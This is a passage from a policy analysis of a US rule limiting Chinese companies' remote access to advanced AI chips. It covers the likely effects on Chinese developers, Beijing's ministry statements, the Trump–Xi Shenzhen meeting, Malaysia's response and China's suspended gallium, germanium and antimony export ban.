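Data centre employees told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on "train abroad, run at home" as a compromise. The companies sent the most demanding work to overseas data centres with the best chips and used domestic data centres to run the finished models for customers. The rule therefore mainly affects training, which a developer cannot easily split among many small operators.

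A company that brings its training back to China needs a large cluster there. Ho thought Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were in the best position because they had invested early in domestic data centres and hardware. He considered the start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent capacity from their rivals. Alibaba could then decide whether to use its spare chips for its own Qwen models or rent them to a competitor. The rule could therefore strengthen China's largest technology companies and weaken its start-ups, even though all of them lose access to chips abroad.

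### Serving users in China

The rule does not restrict the use of chips already inside China, but it could still affect Chinese users, because training work that returns from abroad will compete for those chips. They were already scarce before November. China Money Network reported in October that Chinese companies wanted more than 5 million AI chips in 2026, against an expected domestic supply of 3.5 million.

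The shortage already affects the public. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes Chinese reports from November that DeepSeek had introduced daily limits for non-paying users of its chatbot, restricted the length of their messages and cut off long conversations. Long conversations take more computing power because the model has to process the earlier text each time it produces more. The rule is unlikely to be the main cause of these limits, since existing providers can continue until February, but it will make such shortages harder to relieve.

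Chinese AI companies face enormous demand at home, where more than 700 million people had used generative AI by the end of June, according to an official estimate reported in the state-run Global Times (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that companies planning to run their models on H200s would have to revise their plans now that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. But running models is easier to move to Chinese chips than training them, because it can be done with smaller groups of processors.

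### Serving users abroad

The rule more directly affects Chinese companies that serve foreign customers from rented data centres. If Alibaba rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to offer its Qwen models to Indonesian businesses, the data centre needs a licence, even though no one in China uses the service. Alibaba could serve those customers from China instead, but that would use scarce domestic chips, and the greater distance would slow responses. Some foreign customers would also object to sending their data to China.

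Chinese models can still spread under the rule. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone can download and run. When a German company rents H100s to run a copy of V4-Pro, the customer is German, so the end-use control does not apply. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick 2026) argues that American leadership in chips and cloud services helps Chinese developers by giving their models a platform. The developers keep their foreign users but may earn nothing from them, because the payments go to whoever runs the model. The rule could therefore reduce Chinese companies' foreign revenue without doing much to reduce the use of Chinese AI.

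The exemption for commercial recommender systems protects another part of Chinese AI companies' foreign business. ByteDance relies on these systems for TikTok, which has more than one billion users, and Alibaba relies on them for online shops such as AliExpress. The systems need to respond quickly to users in many countries, so moving them all to China would be difficult.

Despite the exemption, a shopping or video platform's chatbot for shoppers or tool for generating video would still count towards the threshold unless BIS treated it as part of the recommender system. The paused loan in Malaysia shows the difficulty for lenders. ByteDance could use the site's chips without limit if it wanted them only for TikTok's recommendations, but if it wanted to train language models there, the operator would need a licence that BIS might refuse, and the bank would be lending against chips with no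 guaranteed tenant.

### Forecasts of the gap with American models

IFP estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months. The writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the gap at six to nine months. They differ more on compute. Wang thinks the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, while IFP estimates that it has about 16 times as much for training.

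The gap could widen through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and American efforts to limit distillation, according to a CNBC report of 29 November that Tao describes. With less compute, a developer has to train smaller models or train for longer, and it can try out fewer ideas before committing to a large training run. Chinese developers would also miss out on new generations of Nvidia chips, which they had been able to rent abroad despite the ban on buying them. Nvidia's best chips are already five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the difference could reach 17 times by 2027, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that supports the controls.

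Anthropic also expects compute to be decisive. It argues that the United States can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 if it keeps its controls and curbs distillation, but that China could compete near the frontier if Washington eases access to compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because its models compete with Chinese ones.

Before BIS issued the rule, forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese developer would match Anthropic's Claude Fable by March 2027. They defined a match as a score of at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Their forecast is compatible with CNBC's. A developer releasing a model by March would have done most of the training before the February deadline for existing rentals, so the rule should mainly affect models released later in 2027.

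Some analysts doubt that the gap in model performance is the right measure of what China could lose. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time", but he thought China could match or beat the United States at making useful AI affordable. Brookings, an American think tank, finds that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficient models and on getting businesses to use AI. On this view, China can be some months behind without serious harm, as long as its companies have enough chips to run good models cheaply. DeepSeek's new limits suggest that they may not have enough yet.

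*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply could also help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes it easier to use many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones. That power is less useful while Chinese companies cannot get enough chips of either kind.

### Distillation as a second cause

The American campaign against distillation will make the rule's effect hard to measure. A developer that distils a model sends it large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model can gain abilities that the original developer used far more compute to create. US officials have warned that this may in some cases infringe intellectual property rights, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026). Beijing rejects the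 accusation that Chinese developers distil American models maliciously.

IFP considers distillation a key reason why Chinese models are only months behind despite the large difference in compute. The America First Policy Institute, which campaigns for tougher policies on China, argues that the steady lag since early 2025 fits a cycle in which Chinese developers distil each new American model and release their own version a few months later. It thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. But a steady lag is weak evidence for this, because Chinese developers could also stay a few months behind by studying published research and copying methods that American companies had shown to work.

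Losing rented compute also affects distillation. A developer that loses its overseas chips has more reason to distil because it can do less training of its own, but it still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, comparing companies may help to separate the causes. A slowdown at Moonshot and MiniMax but not at companies with large domestic clusters would suggest that the loss of rented chips was responsible. If companies with ample compute also slowed down after losing access to American models, the loss of distillation would be the more likely cause.

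## What Beijing said on 17 November

Two Chinese ministries responded to the remote-access rule the day after BIS released it. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the rule economic coercion at his regular briefing and promised "necessary measures". About five hours later, MOFCOM published a written statement that asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. MOFCOM's statement is the better guide to possible retaliation because MOFCOM would probably carry it out.

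### The two texts

Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, posted Guo's answer in Chinese at 3.22 pm. The official English version, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026), is milder in places. In Chinese, Guo accused the United States of "wantonly" interfering in China's trade with other countries and "unjustifiably suppressing" its high-tech industries, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) translates it. Neither adverb appears in the ministry's English. Guo ended by promising *biyao cuoshi*, or "necessary measures", which the ministry translated as "do what is necessary". Neither version commits China to retaliate, since a complaint to the World Trade Organization or more money for Chinese chipmakers would also fulfil the promise.

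The Phoenix TV reporter who asked Guo about the rule mentioned the licences for five countries but not the worldwide control on data centres, which CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) highlighted in its summary. Later in the briefing, an AFP reporter asked whether Beijing knew of any companies in China that had obtained Nvidia technology from Megaspeed. Guo replied only that China's position on American chip exports was "consistent".

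MOFCOM's statement came out that evening. The Yangtse Evening Post republished the Chinese text from the ministry's website at 8.29 pm, and the Global Times published an English version an hour later in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

| Subject | Foreign Ministry | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| National security | The US overstretches the concept and abuses export controls | The same |
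| Third countries | The US interferes in trade and technology cooperation, through "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" | The US interferes in trade between Chinese and foreign companies |
| Agreements | The rule runs against understandings between the two countries | The rule departs from the "important consensus" of the two presidents |
| Supply chains | Disruption to global supply chains | Disruption to global semiconductor supply chains, and damage to market rules |
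| Request | None | A return to consultation and cooperation |
| Next step | "Necessary measures" | Countermeasures if the US persists |

MOFCOM's term for countermeasures, *fanzhi cuoshi*, is more specific than Guo's phrase and clearly means retaliation. MOFCOM said it would act if Washington insisted "on going its own way", but it set no deadline and did not explain what would count as insisting. On a literal reading, the United States met this condition two days later, when the rule took effect. MOFCOM could also wait until 17 February, when the 90 days for existing providers end, or accept a later amendment to the rule as a sign that Washington had changed course.

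MOFCOM also wrote that countermeasures would protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", whereas Guo had spoken of its "rights and interests". The longer phrase appears in the opening article of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and MOFCOM used it in October 2025 to justify sanctions on TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them. But Chinese officials use it so often that it is weak evidence that sanctions are coming.

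### Stretched national security

Both ministries accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security. Their objection is that BIS justifies the rule on military grounds but applies it to civilian customers. BIS answers that the same chips can serve both military and civilian uses, and it can point to its exemption for recommender systems as evidence that it left out uses it considered harmless.

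The Chinese objection has some merit, because officials consider the actual use only when they review a licence application. But China also defines national security broadly in its own controls. In June 2026 MOFCOM cited "national security and interests" when it restricted exports to ten American organisations in response to Washington adding Chinese companies to a list of alleged military companies.

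### Interference in trade with third countries

"Long-arm jurisdiction" began as an American legal term for a court's power over defendants outside its own state. Chinese officials use it for US laws that govern conduct in other countries. Here it refers to the licence that a Malaysian data centre may need to serve a Chinese client, although both companies are outside the United States and the chips may have come from Taiwan without entering American territory.

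The United States answers that the controls follow the technology, so anyone buying chips made with it has to accept the conditions. According to *中國商務部回應美收緊AI芯片出口管制* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Washington's stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

China has claimed similar powers. The rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 and then suspended would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. That weakens its objection in principle to long-arm jurisdiction. Its separate charge of economic coercion is stronger, because BIS has threatened trade restrictions on countries whose governments "tolerate evasion".

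### Breach of the leaders' consensus

Neither ministry named the agreement that the United States had supposedly broken. The most concrete candidate is the trade truce from the Busan meeting, but its terms did not cover advanced AI chips. The main US concession on export controls was to suspend the extension of the Entity List, originally from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). The remote-access rule does not restore that extension, although both apply to companies based on who owns them.

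Washington therefore has a good defence on the written terms. China's case is better if the consensus was a general undertaking to keep the relationship stable, which the presidents had described in May as "constructive strategic stability". MOFCOM seems to read it that way. In August 2026 it complained that the US communications regulator had repeatedly introduced restrictions "since the Busan meeting", as though the meeting ruled out new restrictions in general. Washington has evidently not accepted that broad a reading, because it also tightened chip controls in May.

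The two ministries also described the agreement differently. Guo referred to understandings between the two countries, while MOFCOM attributed the consensus to the heads of state. MOFCOM's wording made the rule a matter between Trump and Xi two days before they were due to meet.

### Harm to supply chains

The last charge was the least specific, as neither ministry named a company, a product or a shortage. Within days, the suspended server deliveries to Southeast Asia gave it some support. But the rule restricts who may use finished chips and does little to limit how many Nvidia can make. BIS can also point to its grace periods and to the licence requirements it removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

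MOFCOM had a stronger argument in August 2025, when the Commerce Department withdrew standing export authorisations from three chip plants in China, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's. Those plants make memory chips for customers around the world, so trouble getting American equipment could have directly reduced supply.

### Earlier statements and what followed

Chinese officials had made most of these accusations before, sometimes in the same words. The record since late 2024 gives some idea of how well such wording predicts what China does next.

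MOFCOM had promised "necessary measures", the phrase Guo used in November 2026, against two earlier US export controls, and it retaliated immediately after only one of them. On 2 December 2024 BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. MOFCOM called this economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Longport's *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2024). The next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it has since paused the ban. Six weeks later it promised "necessary measures" against the AI Diffusion Rule too, but it announced no retaliation aimed at the rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

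MOFCOM acted quickly twice more in 2025. On 12 September the Commerce Department added more Chinese companies, some of them in the chip industry, to the Entity List, and MOFCOM accused it of "unilateralist and bullying practices". On 13 September MOFCOM opened an investigation into whether American chip measures discriminated against China. It attributed the investigation to several years of restrictions, so the new listings may explain only the timing. After the department added more companies on 8 October, MOFCOM complained of long-arm jurisdiction. It announced the TechInsights sanctions and the rare-earth controls on 9 October.

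This speed suggests that MOFCOM had its measures ready. On 28 November 2024, before the December controls, reporters asked about them at a briefing, and MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong objected to "overstretching the concept of national security". The rare-earth controls of October 2025 came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List and were too elaborate for officials to have drafted overnight.

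After the Busan truce, Beijing's responses to chip measures became more restrained. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries from obtaining advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Four days later MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices" but made no threats, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

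In July, Senate leaders prepared to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence policy bill. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. He threatened no countermeasures in the remarks Chow quotes.

| US measure | Official Chinese wording | Chinese action |
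|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | "Necessary measures" | Mineral export ban the next day |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 13 January 2025 | "Necessary measures" | None aimed at the rule |
| Entity List additions, 12 September 2025 | "Bullying practices" | Investigation the next day |
| Entity List additions, 8 October 2025 | "Long-arm jurisdiction" | Sanctions and rare-earth controls the next day |
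| Limits on overseas subsidiaries, 31 May 2026 | Correct "wrong practices" | None tied to the measure |
| Chip bills in Congress, July 2026 | "Arbitrary disruption" | None tied to the bills |
| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | Countermeasures if the US persists | None by 24 November |

MOFCOM's November statement was stronger than its June statement, but not in every respect. In November, MOFCOM added the accusation about the presidents' consensus and a threat of countermeasures. It also hardened its objection from having "always opposed" such measures to being "strongly dissatisfied". But in the Chinese text of the June statement, published by Xinhua, He Yongqian called the harm "serious" three times, and MOFCOM dropped that word in November. She also "urged" the United States to change course, whereas MOFCOM now only "hoped" it would.

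MOFCOM made a similar conditional threat on 12 October 2025, after Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. It promised "corresponding measures" if the United States insisted on going its own way. MOFCOM never had to carry out that threat because the two presidents agreed to the truce before the tariff was due to take effect, whereas the remote-access rule is already in force.

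The best evidence that a protest during the truce can still lead to retaliation comes from telecommunications. On 30 April 2026 the US communications regulator adopted measures against Chinese testing laboratories and telecoms companies, and MOFCOM accused it of discrimination. Zhitongcaijing's *A spokesman for the Department of Commerce answered questions from reporters* (2026) gives 5 August as the date MOFCOM announced countermeasures against the regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. That was about 14 weeks after the April measures, though MOFCOM was responding to a series of American restrictions. The same interval after the remote-access rule would end around 21 February 2027, a few days after the deadline for existing providers. One case cannot support a forecast, but it means a few quiet weeks in November are poor evidence that MOFCOM has dropped its threat.

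### Later briefings

On 18 November Guo opened his briefing with a summary of Xi's speech to business leaders at the APEC summit. Xi had urged countries to resolve differences "through dialogue and consultation" and to keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. MOFCOM's statement had covered the same themes, but Xi, in Guo's summary, did not mention the United States or its chip rule.

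By 23 November reporters had turned to other subjects, and they began that day's briefing by asking about a visit from the Dutch foreign minister and the three-way summit that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin had held in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, Guo told them that China "does not engage in geopolitical rivalry". On 24 November MOFCOM extended the pause on its mineral ban.

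## The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Neither the official Chinese readout nor Trump's public remarks indicate that they discussed the rule. They agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations, and Trump reported a loose understanding on AI safety. But they announced no new terms on chips, tariffs or the trade truce.

### The welcome and the talks

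Trump flew in on 18 November, and Xi met him at the foot of the aircraft stairs. They hugged briefly, and both national anthems played. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Xi had not welcomed any other foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012. Xi was returning the reception Trump had given him in Washington in September. Trump was in China for the APEC summit, not a state visit, so the honours were more than protocol required.

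The two presidents met the next day at Kylin Villa, a state guesthouse. The meeting lasted about an hour, by Ng's account. An unplanned lunch delayed the three-way session with Vladimir Putin, China Money Network reported. That session, the first three-way talks among the leaders, lasted more than an hour, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The three leaders issued a declaration on global security but reached no agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

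Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio attended Trump's meeting with Xi. Their departments had helped draft the new chip curbs, according to China Money Network, so the Chinese side could have raised its objections directly with them. Xi brought Foreign Minister Wang Yi and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads trade talks with Washington, along with the senior Communist Party officials Cai Qi and Huang Kunming. China's published list of attendees doesn't name the commerce minister, whose ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but the list ends with "and others", so the minister may have attended.

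Both leaders were warm in their opening remarks. Xi told Trump that his efforts to steady relations "will go down in history", and added that the two countries had to manage their differences. Trump called Xi a friend and predicted that the two countries were "never going to have a problem" while both men were in charge. He also talked about keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, stopping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and selling China more farm goods. Neither man mentioned chips in the remarks Ng reports.

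### What each side reported

China published a detailed readout at six that evening. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted the English text as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The United States does not appear to have issued a readout. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes a Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen on the morning of 19 November (the evening of 18 November in Washington), some hours before the talks. The American account therefore consists of what Trump told the cameras and reporters.

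| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump's public remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nothing | The US wants to sell China "only older chips" |
| Export controls | Nothing | The two sides are discussing "a very comprehensive deal" |
| AI | Xi: more communication, and AI "always under human control" | Both sides favour "minimum guardrails" |
| Tariffs | Nothing specific; Xi wants more communication on trade | Trade has become more balanced |
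| Trade truce | Nothing | No new expiry date |

Some of the readout's general language could apply to the remote-access rule, but it could equally apply to tariffs or rare earths. Xi called for the two sides to address each other's economic concerns, manage differences they could not yet resolve, and prevent escalation. According to the Chinese account, Trump agreed that they should handle each other's concerns fairly. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a shorter official account, does not mention chips either.

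The omission shows that Beijing chose not to publicise any complaint about the rule. The Chinese side may still have raised it in the meeting, since governments routinely leave awkward exchanges out of readouts. On 17 November MOFCOM had accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' "important consensus". Two days later Xi called on both governments to carry out that consensus, but he didn't accuse the United States of breaking it.

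The readout is more direct on Taiwan. Xi asked the United States to "keep doing the right thing", and according to the Chinese text, Trump answered that his country does not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing was therefore willing to publish a demand when it considered the subject important enough.

The two sides also differ slightly on vocabulary. In September the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese readout, only Trump uses the new term, while Xi still refers to AI.

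### Trump's remarks on chips and Nvidia

Before the meeting, US officials told CNBC that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi, including the espionage allegation against Alice Huang. They expected the talks to focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Xi could still have raised the chip rule himself.

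Trump played down the espionage allegation in public. "Any pretty woman that comes from China, they considered her to be a spy," he said, according to China Money Network.

On 20 November, after Trump had returned from Asia, a reporter asked whether he was considering easing the chip export bans after his meeting with Xi. He replied, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China," but gave no details. Later in the same press conference he said, "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go." AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026) reports both answers.

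The first answer leaves open whether export controls are part of the negotiations. The second is close to existing policy, because the January 2026 rule lets officials consider sales of the H200 to China but not of the newer Blackwell chips. The second answer is little help in predicting what will happen to rentals, because older chips such as the H100 also count towards the remote-access rule's threshold. If Trump wanted to be as tolerant of renting older chips to China as he is of selling them, BIS would have to change the rule or grant licences freely.

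### What the two sides agreed

According to the Chinese readout, the two sides agreed to write an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". This is the only joint commitment from the meeting in an official text, and the plan has no deadline or published contents. The American side has also endorsed the aim, in almost the same phrase, in a White House fact sheet from May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Beijing would presumably want the plan to limit new export controls, but it is uncertain whether Washington would accept that.

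Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator whose wording of Trump's opening remarks differs from Ng's, so its quotations from NBC may also be inexact. The Chinese readout does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails", but Xi's call to guard against AI's security risks is compatible with it.

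Trump's position on guardrails has also been unstable. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reported that he promised in his APEC speech in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI.

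The September summit's more definite results were a dialogue on AI and a planned channel for the two governments to communicate about technology-related incidents, according to Open Magazine's *US, China Agree on Tariff Recommendations for $60 Billion in Goods* (2026). The dialogue could take up the guardrails, but so far they are only a shared preference, and only Trump has described it.

China and the US would cut tariffs on $60 billion of goods, $30 billion in each direction. If that is a year's trade and each side cut its tariffs on the goods by ten percentage points, importers in each country would save about $3 billion a year. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) lists farm goods, wood and cosmetics among the American exports covered, and small appliances, toys and decorations among the Chinese exports. The $38 billion in its title is the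 $30 billion converted to Singapore dollars.

This plan also dates from September. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described it then as a pledge that the two governments had promised to keep working on. The Board of Trade, a joint body the two countries set up after their May summit, met for the first time by video on 13 November. It still has to settle which products qualify, and BigGo Finance reports that the two sides are leaving out goods that raise national security concerns. China Money Network noted that the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no start date for the cuts, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the deal as still "unfinished" a day later.

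**Farm purchases.** Trump said in his opening remarks that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". The Chinese readout mentions Trump's wish for more cooperation on farm products but no promise from Xi. China had already committed in May to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods each year through 2028, according to a White House fact sheet described in Commersant's *china to buy 17 bil in us farm products per year*. No larger figure emerged from Shenzhen. MOFCOM announced only that a working group on agriculture would soon hold its first meeting.

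George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust. He also thought a deal would help Trump in farming states after the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Beijing could offer to buy more soybeans, but that would not settle a dispute over computing power.

BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed to maintain the truce. They had already agreed in September to extend it to 10 January, so this adds nothing new. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered the conditions for a further extension the most important issue between the two countries and thought they might negotiate right up to the deadline (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit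 in Miami in December, so neither had much reason to make a final offer in Shenzhen.

Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest that Trump and Xi had held in 2026. He also told China Money Network that summits were unlikely to change relations substantively, and warned against "excessive illusions".

### Xi's AI proposals at APEC

On 18 November, a few hours before Trump landed, Xi told business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that Asia-Pacific economies should coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, Stan reports. He promoted China's own progress, citing its many new AI models and innovations that had "reached millions of households". According to BigGo Finance, he also criticised trade protectionism.

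Two days earlier, Washington had singled out Brazil and four APEC members (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia) for new chip licences. Xi's message would have appealed to governments that wanted to keep working with both powers. Ng writes that China used its role as host to contrast itself with what it calls American unilateralism.

Trump instead spoke to APEC members mainly about American growth and the trade agreements he expected to sign with some of them soon. He agreed that AI needed watching but called it "almost completely good" and opposed international rules for it.

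Xi proposed coordination, but there is little sign that he offered countries such as Malaysia and Thailand a substitute for the chips they stood to lose. Their data centres depend on Nvidia, and China could hardly promise replacements while its own companies were short of processors. Chinese developers can more easily offer open-weight models, but companies in those countries would still need chips to run them.

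### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia gave the fullest response of the five countries named in the rule. Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil do not appear to have commented on it in the first two weeks.

Malaysia has a lot to lose because its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investment in data centres and cloud computing reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the projects most at risk are those that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies. Some of the damage came before the rule. On 13 November, as the Megaspeed scandal grew, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (*Malaysia says it is working with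 S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

The Malaysian government's first reaction was to cooperate. On 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres should comply and that the rule would help by giving investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services data centres could provide to third parties. He said Malaysia would then notify all 117 approved data centre projects (Bernama, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

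Johari was more guarded about smuggling. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and asked for names and shipping documents. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. The next day a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

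*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that after the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia began preparing an advisory to warn data centre operators about blacklisted firms. The article also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

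On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia had concerns about the American restrictions and had explained its position to Trump in Manila, where Trump stopped on his way to Shenzhen. Malaysia would let the United States require American companies to send the chips they made in Malaysia only to the US market. But it would not accept conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

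Anwar's limit challenged Washington less than it sounded. He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, whereas the remote-access rule covers chips installed in data centres there and the customers who use them. Under his policy, a Chinese company could build a chip factory in Malaysia and still be unable to rent a large cluster of H100s there. Anwar did not promise to protect such rentals, and his trade minister had already told data centres to follow the American rules.

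## The retaliation China held in reserve

MOFCOM threatened countermeasures on 17 November but did not name any. It had several available, including a ban on mineral exports to the United States that would have returned automatically 11 days later. China had also suspended a set of rare-earth controls under the truce, and it was still using blacklists against American organisations.

### The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony

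MOFCOM imposed the mineral ban on 3 December 2024 through *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), under China's Export Control Law. The first clause prohibits exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second clause, which also covers civilian buyers, bars "in principle" exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It also requires stricter checks on who is buying graphite and why.

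Manufacturers use gallium in radar, lasers and some fast chips, and germanium in fibre-optic cable, night-vision lenses and solar cells for satellites. Antimony goes into flame retardants, lead batteries and ammunition. Gallium compounds have no effective substitute in many defence uses, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026).

The notice also makes anyone in any country legally liable for passing the banned Chinese materials on to an American buyer. A Belgian trader who sold Chinese germanium to a wafer maker in Utah would break Chinese law, much as a Malaysian company that resold H100s to Shanghai would break American law. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* notes that earlier Chinese export rules contained no such broad ban on re-exports.

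MOFCOM suspended the second clause in November 2025, after the Busan meeting. The suspension ran until 27 November 2026, according to the regulatory news site ChemRadar. The first clause stayed in force, so the American military and its suppliers remained cut off, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Civilian buyers could get the minerals again, but Chinese exporters still needed licences under older rules, which for gallium and germanium date from August 2023.

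### Why a lapse would have been retaliation

MOFCOM had suspended the clause but never repealed it. If the ministry had done nothing, the ban would have applied again from 28 November, nine days after the remote-access rule took effect. The Straits Times observed that this would have let Beijing retaliate without announcing new restrictions.

Letting the ban resume would have had diplomatic advantages. MOFCOM could have said, without mentioning chips, that a one-year concession had ended on the date set in 2025. American officials would still have understood the connection, because China had originally imposed the ban in response to US chip controls. But they could also have accused China of breaking the newly extended truce.

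MOFCOM instead extended the suspension. Its one-sentence order, dated 23 November and published the next day, suspends the second clause from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 and gives no reason. Xinhua carried the text. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's think tank, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

MOFCOM limited the goodwill to two months, compared with a year the first time. The new end date falls 17 days after the truce is due to expire and three weeks before existing data centres must have American licences for their large Chinese customers. MOFCOM will therefore face the same choice again in January, when it should know more about how strictly BIS is applying the rule.

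### What the ban did to prices and supply

The ban was in force for about 11 months, from December 2024 to 9 November 2025, the end date recorded in Global Trade Alert's *China*. The US Geological Survey's figures for 2025 therefore give a reasonable picture of its effects. They come from Schnebele's summary and two others, Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) and Klochko's *Antimony* (2026).

| | Gallium | Germanium | Antimony |
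|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world output | 99% of primary low-purity metal | Largest producer, but no reliable share | About 36% of mine output |
| US imports of metal, 2024 | 11,000 kg | 21,000 kg | 4,920 tonnes |
| US imports of metal, 2025 | 25,000 kg | 7,000 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| US imports of oxide, 2024 | Not listed | 11,000 kg | 24,000 tonnes |
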